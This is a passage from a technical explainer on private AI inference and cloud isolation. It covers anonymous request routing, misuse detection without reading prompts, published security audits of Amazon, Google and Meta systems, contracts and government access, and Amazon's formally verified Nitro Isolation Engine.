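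Even then, the insider wouldn't know whose request it was unless the text gave it away. Apple calls this property non-targetability. To achieve it, the service has to choose a server without knowing who is asking. Meta does so in five steps:

1. WhatsApp gets an anonymous token from Meta, which proves that a request comes from a genuine user without showing which one.
2. The phone adds an outer layer of encryption to the request and sends it to a relay run by Fastly, another internet company. Fastly sees the phone's network address but can't read the request.
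3. Fastly removes the address and forwards the request to Meta.
4. Meta's gateway removes the outer encryption, checks the token and chooses a server. The prompt is still encrypted.
5. The TEE on the chosen server decrypts the prompt.

With this protocol, called Oblivious HTTP, Meta and Fastly could identify the sender only by working together. Fastly distributes the public keys because Meta could otherwise try to mark one user by giving that person a key nobody else has.

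After the gateway has chosen a server, some features send the rest of the traffic directly through Meta's network, which may reveal the user's address. Meta prevents an insider from choosing the server in advance through random selection, a minimum number of servers to choose from, and strict limits on retries. Without a retry limit, an insider could keep breaking the connection until the phone reached a compromised server. These measures don't help against someone who sees which server is handling traffic from a user's address and can break into that server before the session ends.

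Google sends all traffic through relays run by other companies and uses anonymous tokens. Apple's 2024 design works similarly. Microsoft supports a relay but doesn't require one. *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing Preview* says that Microsoft's load balancers can identify the client but can't read the prompt. A business can set up its own relay outside Microsoft's cloud, so that Microsoft learns only which business sent a request. Without a relay, nothing in the published design stops an insider from steering a customer's requests, although the insider would still have to defeat the TEE to read them.

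| | Apple | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the prompt is decrypted | On a server that the device has verified | In a front-end server's TEE | In the chosen server's TEE | In the TEE of any machine with the current key |
| Hardware | Apple chips; on Google's cloud, Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip | AMD SEV-SNP and hardened TPUs | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 |
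| Does the user's device check an attestation first? | Yes | Partly; it relies on a key that Google issues after its own check | Yes | Yes, for the encryption key |
| Can outsiders inspect the software? | Yes, all programs | Published hashes; code open to hired auditors | Programs, for eligible researchers; not models or system prompts | Public ledger; some code is proprietary |
| What leaves the protected area | Predefined logs and measurements | Nothing by default; anonymous statistics | Approved logs, measurements, search queries | Length of answers, health checks |
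| Does routing stop an insider from choosing the server? | Yes, by design | Yes, by design | Yes, but the user's address may show afterwards | Only with an optional relay |
| Position in 2026 | In use; Google's cloud added in a summer preview | In use | In use | Apparently a preview, for Whisper only |

### How can a provider detect misuse that it can't read?

AI providers try to catch people who use their models to attack computer systems or develop biological weapons. They also look for large-scale copying, in which a competitor collects a model's answers and trains its own model on them. In a conventional service, an automatic classifier flags a suspicious conversation, a person reads it, and investigators check the account's other activity. A private service can keep the classifier but loses much of the human review and investigation.

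Microsoft's design runs its content-safety models inside TEEs, where they filter both prompts and answers. Meta also uses classifiers, and NCC Group (2025) lists a separate "Output Guard" model among the parts of the service it reviewed. Meta takes steps to avoid learning the classifiers' results, including hiding how much data is sent to them, because that amount might reveal the results.

A classifier of this kind can block a dangerous answer, but Meta doesn't find out who asked for it. Meta's staff can't tell one person rewording a forbidden question 40 times from 40 people asking for help with an email. The servers keep nothing between requests, and the phone resends the earlier conversation each time. The classifier can therefore judge a whole conversation but can't connect it with one from last week. A person who spreads a dangerous project over several harmless-looking conversations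 has a better chance of escaping notice.

Large-scale copying is even harder to detect, because each request may be harmless on its own. Anonymous tokens let a service limit each user's requests, but if the limit were 200 a day, someone with 1,000 fake accounts could still collect 200,000 answers daily. A conventional provider might notice that the accounts were asking similar questions, while the operator of a private service would see only valid tokens. The operator could still look for suspicious patterns when accounts sign up, since it issues the tokens to identifiable accounts or devices. Apple, Google and Meta also offer these services mainly through features of their own products, which makes bulk copying less convenient than through a programming interface.

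Businesses that use the most capable models through a cloud platform get less privacy. On Amazon Bedrock, a business usually can't use Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 unless it accepts 30 days' storage and possible human review.

Bedrock customers also have to check a separate storage setting because, according to AWS, the Responses API stores responses by default so that an application can continue a conversation later. Those copies are for the customer's own use, but they are kept outside the locked-down servers that run the model.

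One argument for privacy is that most people whose conversations are flagged for review may have done nothing wrong. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and ten of them are dangerous. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would send reviewers about 10,000 conversations, more than 99.9% of them harmless. Courts can also demand stored conversations, and thieves can steal them. The rules on who may read them can change quickly, as they did for Fable 5 on Bedrock in 2026.

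One argument for oversight is that classifiers can miss dangerous conversations. If nobody can read conversations, the provider may not learn that attackers have found a way around its classifier until the harm is done. Even then, it can't easily work out what the attacker learned or which account to close. Most victims of a biological attack would be people who never used the service and had no say in its privacy rules.

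A service could try to combine the two by having the attested software encrypt flagged conversations for a small review team and release nothing else. Users' devices could check this rule before sending a prompt, so the provider couldn't secretly widen it. None of the four companies describes such an arrangement. It would still expose the 10,000 innocent conversations in the example, but it would be better than storing everyone's traffic for 30 days. For summaries of WhatsApp messages, the risk of serious misuse seems too small to justify even this access. The case for it is much stronger for a model that accepts any question and could give real help with a biological weapon.

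## What have outside reviewers checked, and what do contracts add?

Customers can't look inside most of the systems that are supposed to keep cloud staff out, so Amazon, Google and Meta have hired security consultancies to examine them and publish reports. The two reviews of Amazon's systems cover only their design. The consultants for Google and Meta also read code, and found flaws.

### Seven claims about Nitro

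Amazon hired NCC Group in late 2022 to review the design of the Nitro System, and Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, announced the result on 3 May 2023. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the full report, assess seven claims about Amazon's production servers:

1. No employee can log in to the server underneath a customer's virtual machine (VM).
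2. No administrative command can reach customer content on that server.
3. No employee can reach customer content on the server's own disks or on encrypted remote disks.
4. No employee can read encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. Administrative commands always require authentication and authorisation.
6. Amazon always logs the use of these commands.
7. Servers run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can put code on them directly.

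NCC concluded that Nitro's architecture fully supports all seven claims. Liguori quotes the English summary, in which NCC found that, "as a matter of design", Nitro had "no gaps" that would compromise them.

The words "as a matter of design" limit the finding considerably. The consultants interviewed senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer. They read internal documents on an Amazon system without taking copies, and saw other material by screen sharing. They didn't test a server or study the code of any component in depth. The review also left out the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards and their software, most of the EC2 control plane, and physical security. Redford and Kuan state that they can't vouch for the accuracy of what Amazon told them or confirm that the finished system matches the design.

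These exclusions matter most for the second claim. NCC found no command in the design that returns customer data. But the hypervisor and the cards carry out the commands, so a bug in either could make a harmless command return customer data, and NCC wasn't looking for such bugs. The third claim doesn't cover unencrypted remote disks, which customers can still choose, so it doesn't help a model owner who stores weights on one.

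On the seventh claim, NCC concluded that Amazon's procedures would stop even a malicious Nitro developer from slipping unauthorised functions into the software, which is more than interviews can easily support. Part of its reasoning was that everyone with authority has an incentive to prevent this, since Amazon's staff have no business need for customer data. That is a fair description of ordinary employees, but it is less reassuring about someone whom a foreign government has bribed or threatened to obtain a valuable model.

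According to the review, quotas limit how many machines one operator can affect in a given period, so a stolen credential can't shut down a large part of the cloud at once. Amazon's internal attack team also tests whether the monitoring system detects suspicious commands and whether people respond.

NCC's findings cover Nitro as Amazon described it in early 2023, before Amazon added the Nitro Isolation Engine. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect that component's source code and proofs, which would be a much more thorough check than interviews about a design.

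### Amazon's Kubernetes service

In 2025, NCC did a similar review of Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS). Kubernetes is widely used software that assigns programs to servers and restarts the programs when they fail. Amazon runs the machines that do this, and the customer's programs run on other machines. A model owner might use EKS to manage the servers that hold its weights.

Natesan and Leadbeater confirmed all eight of Amazon's claims after six weeks' work, in *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service Platform Architecture Security Review* (2025). Most of the claims resemble the Nitro claims, but a useful new one is that a customer who turns on audit logs can see everything Amazon's staff do through the control interface of the customer's cluster.

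NCC again relied on interviews and documents and did no hands-on testing. Amazon says its staff can't reach customer content because they can run only commands on an approved list. NCC confirmed the claim on that basis, but its review didn't cover the list or the code that enforces it. If someone had added a command that prints the contents of any file, the review might have missed it. NCC also didn't cover automated accounts or who holds their credentials, so its finding is little evidence of protection against an attacker who steals those credentials.

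Neither review covers Mantle, the engine behind Bedrock. The Nitro findings are relevant to the servers underneath Mantle, but they don't establish what the Bedrock team can do with the VMs it owns, or who can handle the model files that companies such as Anthropic deliver. A model owner would need a review of Mantle to answer those questions.

### Audits that looked at code

Google got a more thorough examination of Private AI Compute. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) describes 100 person-days of work by NCC, 15 of which went into the public report. The consultants read the full code of the server that receives users' requests and examined parts of the encryption, attestation and logging. They didn't review the AMD-based computing platform or the phone apps.

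Parts of NCC's review depended on Google. To check that a crash wouldn't save users' data to a file, NCC watched by screen sharing while Google crashed three programs, and no file appeared. NCC couldn't confirm that these were the only programs that handle raw user data.

NCC reported 11 findings, three of them medium risk and the rest lower. Two of the medium-risk findings could let an attacker overload a program. The third concerns the relay that hides users' network addresses. If only one person contacts the service in a given minute and one prompt arrives a moment later, an insider who can see both times can guess who sent the prompt. Anderson and colleagues consider timing attacks the most prominent remaining privacy risk, because a lone insider could in principle carry one out and would probably escape notice. Google replied that the service has enough users to make such matching difficult.

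The report lists all 11 findings as "Reported" and none as fixed. Google said it was working on them and had already corrected some smaller problems. Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025) lists, as related work, a later audit of another part of the service, its server-side memory, dated September 2026.

Meta's Private Processing had the most serious published flaws. NCC spent 115 person-days on it in the first half of 2025, according to NCC Group, and covered the implementation as well as the design. Trail of Bits did a separate 12-week review. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity. Several would have undermined the attestation that is supposed to protect users from Meta's own staff:

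| High-severity finding | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Attestations had no guarantee of freshness | An attacker could reuse an old one |
| The app didn't compare the reported firmware version with the chip's certificate | A chip with outdated firmware might have passed as current |
| Attestation wasn't tied to Meta's own machines | An attacker might have used an AMD server in their own laboratory |
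| A malicious host could pass harmful settings or hardware descriptions to the protected VM | Approved software could have ended up under the attacker's control |
| Servers running models didn't verify the GPU's attestation | Prompts could have reached a GPU without the expected protection |

The first flaw was a missing freshness check. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an attacker who extracts the secret keys for a single connection. Normally this would expose only that connection. Without a freshness check, the attacker could save the attestation that went with the keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and present the same attestation to every phone that connected. The phones would accept it and send their users' messages. WhatsApp now closes this gap by sending a random number for each connection.

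Trail of Bits says that Meta has patched the flaws that compromised its privacy model. CyberInsider (2026) reports that Meta addressed every issue before release, but not every issue was removed. The public log of Meta's software still relies on a single honest party, which was one of the minor findings.

NCC found no gaps in Amazon's systems, but these numbers don't show that those systems are safer. Most complex software has bugs, and consultants who read the code will usually find some. Outside reviewers can also test a live cloud system. NCC Group's *Public Report* on Google's Confidential Space describes a 2025 assessment that consisted mainly of dynamic testing in a production environment. Amazon could commission similar testing for Nitro.

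### What the service terms add

AWS's *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation of its zero operator access* states that the company designs all its systems to keep staff from accessing customer content "for unauthorized purposes", and that it commits to this in its Customer Agreement and Service Terms. If Amazon breaks that commitment, the customer has a claim for breach of contract.

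The contractual promise covers more systems than any review has, but it is weaker than "no technical means" of access because it allows authorised access, such as the human review of Fable 5 prompts that customers accept when they opt in. It also binds the company but not a bribed technician, who has no contract with the model owner and may be in another country by the time anyone sues.

A contract is useful only if the customer discovers the breach. Suppose a breach would cost the provider $500 million in damages and lost business, but customers would discover only one in ten. The expected cost to the provider is then

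0.1 × $500 million = $50 million

If better logs raised the chance of discovery to one in two, the same clause would be worth $250 million as a deterrent. Technical evidence therefore strengthens the contract even when it doesn't prevent anything. The damages may still be inadequate, because cloud contracts commonly cap the provider's liability and payment can't make stolen weights secret again.

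A contract also offers little protection if the company that could enforce it wants it broken. Cloudflare and Fastly, which run Google's relay, could help Google identify users, though Anderson and colleagues note that this would violate their contract with Google. The contract would deter them from helping a rogue Google employee, but Google would be unlikely to sue them for supplying information that Google itself had requested.

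### Can a government order the data, or new software?

A court order to disclose data usually covers what a company has or can obtain. If Amazon has no technical means of reading a VM's memory, it can truthfully reply that it has nothing to produce. That is an advantage over a system where an engineer could log in and copy the data, since the company could then only argue that it shouldn't have to hand it over.

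The reply doesn't cover everything Amazon holds. Natesan and Leadbeater explain that Amazon's definition of customer content excludes account information and the labels customers attach to their machines. An order could also cover an unencrypted disk, or the prompts that Bedrock stores for 30 days for some models. And a government that wants the weights can send its order to the model owner, who has the key.

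Whether a government could make the provider write new software to extract the data depends on the country, and in the United States it isn't settled. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court ruled on the question. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act allows the government to require communications companies to maintain the ability to remove encryption they have applied themselves, and generally forbids the companies to reveal the order.

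Nitro would make such an order awkward to carry out. According to Redford and Kuan, the design doesn't allow staff to give a single server its own patch or software version. To spy on one customer, Amazon would have to change the deployment system itself or send the altered software to many servers, which would involve more people and create more records. But Amazon controls that system, so the design makes spying harder but doesn't rule it out. NCC's report gives no assurance about later changes, whether "choisis ou contraints" (chosen or forced). The German edition, Redford and Kuan's *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (2023), includes the same reservation but not that phrase.

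NCC's review of Google, by Anderson and colleagues, was more explicit. It concludes that Private AI Compute protects users well from malicious insiders, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose their data. It describes how Google could use Borg Prime, its central authorisation system, to approve a modified server that sends a copy of each prompt elsewhere. The relays would still hide who sent each prompt, unless a court also ordered Cloudflare or Fastly to cooperate. NCC considers some power of this kind unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process the prompts.

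NCC thought Google's plan to let outsiders inspect its attestations would probably make even a court-ordered change detectable. The government could still get the data, but it would have trouble keeping the operation secret, which might make the order pointless for an investigation that depends on secrecy.

### Who would notice if a promise became false?

| | Outside review | Contract | Attestation |
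|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check? | Consultants whom the provider admits | The customer, then a court | The customer or user, if the service supplies the evidence |
| How often? | Once, unless the provider commissions another | Always in force, but tested only in a dispute | At every start, key release or connection |
| What would reveal that the promise had become false? | Another review, a leak or an incident | A leak, an incident or a whistleblower | A measurement that doesn't match the approved one |
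| What could go unnoticed? | Any change after the review, and anything out of scope | Any breach that leaves no evidence | Bugs in approved code, or a false signature |

If Amazon changed the Nitro hypervisor so that staff could read customers' memory, the change would breach the contract, but neither the contract nor NCC's 2023 report would reveal it. Of the three safeguards, only attestation could reveal the change by itself, and it would not do so if Amazon, which signs Nitro's attestations, signed a false one.

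Private AI Compute had a related problem at the time of NCC's review. Anderson and colleagues found that "only Google, and external auditors granted access by Google" could verify whether someone had compromised the system. Users therefore had to rely on a review even for the part of the design meant to replace trust with evidence.

Attestation depends on outside review, as the WhatsApp audit shows. The app already checked signed statements from AMD's chips, but Trail of Bits found that an attacker could replay them. Users could not have discovered this by running the check, because a replayed statement would have passed.

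A large AI developer has more bargaining power than an ordinary customer and could ask for a contract that requires the provider to let a reviewer chosen by the developer examine its systems, including Mantle, and to repeat the review after any major change to the hypervisor. The contract could also require advance notice of new software measurements, so that an unannounced one would be evidence of a breach. The provider might refuse some of these terms for security reasons, since every reviewer with access to its code is another possible insider.

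## What has been mathematically proved about isolation, and under which assumptions?

The consultants who reviewed Nitro in 2023 didn't look at the hypervisor's code, and those who read Google's and Meta's code could report only the flaws they found. In formal verification, engineers instead state in mathematical language what a program must do, then prove that it does so for every possible input. Amazon has done this for part of the Nitro Isolation Engine (NIE), the small component that keeps customers' virtual machines (VMs) apart on its newest servers.

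Testing can't cover every input. A function that takes one 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take 585 years. A hypervisor's behavior also depends on what it has done before, which multiplies the cases. A proof covers all the cases at once, just as the proof that two even numbers have an even sum covers every pair of even numbers.

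A proof covers only the requirements that engineers wrote down. If they forget to require that the program erase memory before another customer gets it, they can correctly prove that a program meets all its requirements even though it leaks one customer's data to the next.

### A small engine beneath the hypervisor

Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* traces the design to John Rushby, who coined the term "separation kernel" in 1981. A separation kernel only keeps the compartments of a system apart. Other software decides how many compartments there are, how much memory each one gets and when it runs. From 2017 the Nitro hypervisor did both jobs, and Amazon hadn't designed it to be mathematically verified. For its Graviton5 processors, Amazon moved the isolation work into a new program, the Nitro Isolation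 Engine (NIE), which runs underneath the rest of the hypervisor.

The engine controls which memory a VM can reach through a set of address tables called the stage 2 tables. These tables are the main hardware feature that the engine controls, according to *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025). When a program in a VM reads address 1,000, the processor translates the address twice. The VM's own tables might turn 1,000 into 5,000, which the VM's operating system treats as a location in physical memory. The stage 2 tables then turn 5,000 into the real location, say 82,000. If no stage 2 entry leads to a page of memory, the VM can't reach that page whatever its software does.

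The rest of the hypervisor still creates VMs, schedules them and moves them between servers, but it no longer has permission to access their memory. To give a VM another page, it has to send the engine a request, called a hypercall, which the engine checks before acting. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the engine also mediates the hypervisor's access to the VMs' processor registers and devices.

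Intel's TDX module and Arm's monitor do a similar job for confidential VMs, which are designed to keep out the cloud provider. Amazon, however, writes, signs and updates the NIE itself.

The engine still helps against individual insiders. NCC Group found that no administrative command returns customer data, but this didn't rule out a hypervisor bug that exposes it. On a Graviton5 server, such a bug alone shouldn't expose the data, because the larger hypervisor can't read customers' memory. An attacker who took over that hypervisor would also need to find a flaw in the engine.

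### From Rust code to a theorem

Amazon wrote the engine in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. The proofs use μRust, a smaller version that leaves out features that make programs much harder to reason about. One such feature is dynamic dispatch, where the program chooses during execution which code a call will run.

The proofs are in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. This kind of software lets people build a proof step by step and rejects any step that breaks the rules of logic. AWS's *Isabelle/HOL* explains that only a limited part of a proof assistant's code, its kernel, can create a theorem. A mistake elsewhere in the tool may waste an engineer's time, but it shouldn't produce a false theorem.

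Isabelle's higher-order logic is rich enough to describe a hypervisor, but people have to guide much of the proof. Fully automatic provers exist for simpler logics. Amazon also uses lighter tools on the engine, including Kani, which checks Rust programs automatically within set limits.

To see how the method works, take the moment when the engine erases a page before another VM gets it. The engineers write a contract, which describes memory before and after the function runs. A simplified version is

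{ page ↦ old ∗ rest } erase(page) { page ↦ 0 ∗ rest }

The left-hand side is the precondition, in which the page holds some old value, and the right-hand side is the postcondition, in which it holds zero. The star comes from separation logic and means that the page and the rest of memory don't overlap. Because "rest" is the same on both sides, the function must also leave all other memory unchanged. A server with one tebibyte of memory has about 268 million 4-kilobyte pages, and without the star the engineers would need another way to state that the function changes only one of them.

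They then have to show that the code fulfils the contract. Isabelle contains a definition of what each μRust instruction does, so theorems can be proved about μRust programs. The proof tools work backwards from the postcondition to calculate the weakest precondition, which is the least that must be true before the code runs for the postcondition to hold afterwards.

Amazon Science gives the expression x + y as an example. Its weakest precondition is that the sum fits into the space reserved for it. Suppose that space is 8 bits, which can hold numbers up to 255. If the contract guarantees that x and y are each at most 100, their sum can't exceed 200 and the proof succeeds. If the contract allows each to be as high as 150, the sum could be 300, and the proof fails until someone fixes the code or tightens the contract.

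Real contracts are much longer, even for events that are easy to describe. For example, if a virtual processor that is already running requests to be switched on, the engine should return an error code meaning "already on" and change nothing else. Most of the contract's complexity comes from the detail of the model and from the other error checks the engine must complete before returning that code.

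Wilson describes the overall method as compositional, meaning that the engineers prove each module separately and then combine the results. When they verify a function that calls the erasing function, they can rely on the erasing function's contract without checking its code again.

The engine also has to work when many of a Graviton5's 192 cores call it at once. If two cores both check that a page is free and then both assign it, two customers can end up sharing the page even though each core followed the rules. Locks prevent this by making one core wait for the other. Mulligan reports that Amazon proved the engine's locks correct with two other tools, Iris and Verus. Amazon Science leaves the wider reasoning about concurrent code to a future post. An outside reviewer would have good reason to look closely at concurrency, because concurrency errors are easy to miss and hard to reproduce.

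### What did Amazon prove?

Amazon claims five properties for the parts of the engine that it has verified:

- Functional correctness: each operation does exactly what its contract requires.
- Memory safety: the code never reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use.
- Absence of runtime errors: the code never reaches a point where Rust would stop the program.
- Integrity: an operation on one VM doesn't change another VM's private state.
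- Confidentiality: an observer can't learn a VM's private data, apart from permitted disclosures.

The first three come from a single result, total correctness. If the precondition holds, the code always finishes, and does so in a state the contract allows. Code that crashed halfway or looped forever would not meet this standard.

Integrity is fairly simple to write down. Let s be the state of the machine before an operation on VM w, and s′ the state afterwards. For any other VM v,

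private(v, s′) = private(v, s)

Here private(v, s) is everything in state s that belongs to v alone, such as its memory and registers.

Proving confidentiality and integrity requires a more abstract description of the engine, in which each hypercall is one indivisible step from one state to the next. Amazon connects this description to the detailed contracts through refinement, a technique that shows the code does only what the abstract description allows. Without that link, the engineers could have proved the design secure while the code did something else.

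### Confidentiality as a comparison of two runs

Confidentiality is harder to define, because a program can give away a secret without copying it. Amazon Science describes two machines, each with a public register that an observer can see and a private one that the observer can't. Both public registers start at 0, while the private register contains 0 in one machine and 1 in the other. Both machines then run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private register is 1. The program never copies the secret, but the public registers now differ, so the observer can work out which secret each machine held.

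The definition therefore compares two runs that differ only in the secret. Write s ≈ₒ t if an observer o sees the same thing in states s and t. An operation a turns s into s′ and t into t′. The operation is safe if

s ≈ₒ t implies s′ ≈ₒ t′

An operation satisfies noninterference if any two states that look the same to an observer before it still look the same afterwards. The name means that the secret has no influence on what the observer sees. If every operation satisfies noninterference, so does any sequence of them, because each operation starts from two states that still look the same.

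Suppose VM A holds a model's weights and its neighbour, VM B, belongs to an attacker. A page of A's memory contains the weight 0.2 in one run and 0.7 in the other. A shuts down, and the hypervisor sends the engine a request to give the page to B. If the engine erases the page first, B reads 0 in both runs and the attacker learns nothing. If the engine skips that step, B reads 0.2 in one run and 0.7 in the other. The states then no longer look the same to B, so the theorem is false and any attempt to prove it would fail at this step.

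A VM has to reveal some things in order to function. When it asks to shut down, the hypervisor must find out. If A's program shuts down only when a certain weight is above 0.5, the request reveals something about that weight, and the engine can't be blamed for passing it on. Amazon therefore proves noninterference "up to" permitted disclosures. If D(s, a) is the information that operation a may reveal in state s, the general form becomes

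s ≈ₒ t and D(s, a) = D(t, a) together imply s′ ≈ₒ t′

The two runs now have to look alike only when the permitted disclosures are the same in both.

The value of this theorem depends on which disclosures Amazon chose to permit and how it defined the observer. If D, the list of permitted disclosures, included all of A's memory, the theorem would hold even for an engine that published every secret. A proof against a neighbouring VM that sees only its own memory would also be much weaker than a proof against someone who has taken over the rest of the hypervisor. In their 2026 talk *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Amazon verification scientists Chong and Dockins call their definition of the observer "expansive" and say that it covers someone monitoring the system's actions. That is the right direction, but a reviewer would have to read the definition to judge how far it goes.

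Even a perfect theorem of this kind wouldn't stop the software inside VM A from sending the weights out over the network itself.

### How much of the engine do the proofs cover?

Amazon's accounts of the coverage don't agree with one another.

| Source | Lines of models and proofs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Mulligan, December 2025 | About 260,000 | "All operations", including VM creation, memory mapping and abort handling |
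| Chong and Dockins, 2026 | About 260,000 | "All operations", with the same examples |
| Saidi, 2026 | Not given | Hypercalls that start, run and shut down a VM |
| Chong and colleagues, 2026 | About 330,000 | Core VM-management hypercalls, guest power management, various utility hypercalls and part of abort handling |

An abort occurs when a VM uses an address that the tables don't allow or when the hardware reports an error. The processor then interrupts the VM and hands control to the engine.

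Chong, Dockins and colleagues give the most exact of these accounts in the summary of a talk for a 2026 conference on theorem proving. They list what the proofs "currently" cover and name two things still to come, the management of PCI devices and the virtual interrupt controller. But they also repeat the older statement that the system behaves as specified for all operations. Most likely, "all operations" always meant all the operations Amazon had specified at the time, and the coverage didn't shrink in 2026. Even so, a reader of the December announcement would reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that the proofs were complete.

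The number of lines doesn't show how much the proofs cover, because much of the text is specifications, including a description of the Graviton5 processor. The 70,000 lines that Amazon added could be newly verified functions, a more detailed model or longer proofs.

The unverified parts matter more than their number suggests, because the argument about sequences of events requires each operation to start from a valid state left by the previous one. If a VM's history includes an unverified operation, the argument holds only if that operation is also safe. Saidi accordingly claims isolation for any sequence of events "covered by the verification". Amazon tests the unverified parts, and they may well be correct, but for those parts customers are relying on testing rather than proof.

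### Why do devices matter so much for AI?

PCI is the standard connection between a server and its devices, including GPUs and other accelerators. These devices read and write the server's memory directly, which is how weights get to an accelerator quickly. The stage 2 tables alone don't restrict a device, because those tables control the memory accesses that the processor's cores make for a VM. A separate piece of hardware, the IOMMU, uses its own tables to check each device's memory requests.

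In Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure* (2026), the head of the security company BlueRock says that without this check, a compromised device driver could use its device to read or overwrite arbitrary memory. BlueRock had just added IOMMU protection on AMD machines to NOVA, its small open-source hypervisor, which is still experimental. The company has a commercial interest in describing this danger, but the danger is well known.

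Suppose a bug in the engine's code for assigning a GPU to a VM puts someone else's page in the GPU's tables. The customer with the GPU could then use it to copy that page, even if every proved hypercall worked correctly and the stage 2 tables were right. On Nitro servers, disks and network connections also reach a VM as devices, so a VM without an accelerator depends on this code too.

The virtual interrupt controller is a less obvious risk. It signals a VM when an event needs handling, such as the arrival of data. A mistake there seems more likely to crash or stall a VM than to expose its memory, although the timing and number of interrupts can reveal what another VM on the same machine is doing.

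The engine runs only on Graviton5 servers, so the question may not yet apply to the largest AI models. It became generally available in June 2026 with the first two server types, M9g and M9gd. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026) lists six more that Amazon announced in December, two of them as previews. These offer extra memory, local storage, higher clock speeds or faster networking, and none is described as having an accelerator.

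Amazon's newest NVIDIA machines, which PCQuest calls P7-VeraRubin UltraServers, are a separate product, and the Vera Rubin rack contains NVIDIA's own processors. It is unclear whether any of the Graviton processors in Amazon's Trainium servers are fifth-generation.

A model owner therefore can't assume that the proofs apply to the machine that holds its weights while they are in use. The proofs are more relevant to the smaller VMs that handle keys or route prompts, which a company could run on Graviton5 servers.

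### What do the proofs take for granted?

Saidi says the proofs assume, among other things, that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. The proofs cover the source code, but the processor runs the machine code compiled from it. If the compiler translated the erasing function wrongly, the server could leak data even though the theorem about the source code would still be true.

Other researchers have removed this assumption for their own programs. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports on a proof about the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal. AI agents produced about 1.2 million lines to check the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million more to show that the machine instructions follow it. The agents flagged 1% of the code for people to review. The work suggests that the labour of proving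 compiled code is becoming less of an obstacle, although a hypervisor, unlike Signal's library, has to control the hardware and serve many cores at once.

The hardware assumption is that the processor follows its published architecture and that Amazon's mathematical model describes that architecture correctly. Arm processors, for example, may let one core see another core's writes in a different order from the one in the program. A proof using a model in which all writes appear in order would not rule out bugs that depend on this reordering. Amazon reduces the risk of such modeling errors with conformance testing. Isabelle can turn some specifications into executable programs, so engineers can give the model and the real system the same inputs and compare the results. This testing can't rule out mismatches on inputs they haven't tried.

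Several kinds of attack lie outside the theorems altogether:

- Side channels. Two runs can leave identical values in every register and still take different amounts of time. A definition of the observer that leaves out time treats them as the same. For this danger AWS relies on its limits on sharing cores and caches, not on the proofs.
- Physical attack. A technician who reads the memory chips with a probe never sends the engine a request, so it doesn't matter how correctly the engine would have answered.
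- Firmware. Other software starts the server before the engine runs and could load something else in its place. Wilson (2026), in the summary of his June talk, says that Amazon began its formal work by proving some properties of early boot firmware and of the Nitro Controller's command interface. Those are separate results about parts of those components.
- The deployment pipeline. An insider who got an altered engine through the pipeline would leave the theorem about the original intact, and it would protect nobody.

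The last of these matters most for insider threats. Proofs make accidental bugs in the verified code very unlikely, which also helps against intruders who hope to exploit one. They could also make a malicious change harder to hide, if Amazon's pipeline blocks any version of the engine whose proof fails. A programmer who removed the erasing step would then have to change the specification too, where colleagues would probably notice. Amazon promises to maintain the proofs as it adds features, but in its announcements it hasn't said whether a failed proof blocks a release, or described a way for customers to check that their server is running the proved version.

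### How does this compare with seL4, SeKVM and Arm's firmware?

The best-known predecessor is seL4, a microkernel (an operating system core stripped down to a few basic functions). Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, describes it as the first kernel with a formally verified implementation. Keeping a kernel small helps security on its own, but even a few thousand lines of code can contain a serious mistake. Heiser notes that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in commercial systems built around microkernels, including QNX and INTEGRITY.

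The team needed about ten person-years to verify some 9,000 lines of code. According to AWS, the proof had about a quarter of a million lines when the team first announced it, roughly 28 for each line of code. KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and the parts of Linux it uses total more than two million lines. At the same ratio, a proof covering them would need over 50 million lines, which explains why Amazon verified a small engine and not the rest of its hypervisor.

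The seL4 proofs go further than Amazon's in one respect. According to seL4's own summary, in some configurations they extend to the machine code, so they don't rely on the compiler being correct. They also cover confidentiality and integrity where the configuration supports it. However, Heiser (2019), in *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy*, listed the kernel's start-up code as unverified, the caches as only abstractly modelled, and timing channels as not ruled out.

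SeKVM is closer to Amazon's design. In 2021, researchers at Columbia University moved the KVM code that protects VMs into a core of fewer than 4,000 lines. The rest of KVM lost its access to the VMs' memory and had to go through the core, as Amazon's hypervisor now has to go through the NIE. The researchers proved that the core keeps each VM's data confidential and intact even if the rest of KVM is malicious, and later extended the work to the way Arm processors reorder memory operations. SeKVM showed that it was possible to prove this for an existing hypervisor without completely rewriting it, but it remained a research system.

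Columbia researchers also worked with Arm on the firmware for CCA, Arm's technology for confidential VMs. In 2022 they published proofs about an early version of the monitor that keeps the hypervisor out of protected VMs. Of these projects, this one deals most directly with a hostile cloud provider, since the monitor has to protect VMs even when the provider's own hypervisor is the attacker. The proofs don't automatically apply to the firmware that a manufacturer eventually ships, which may contain new features and different code.

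| | Verified code | Main results | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
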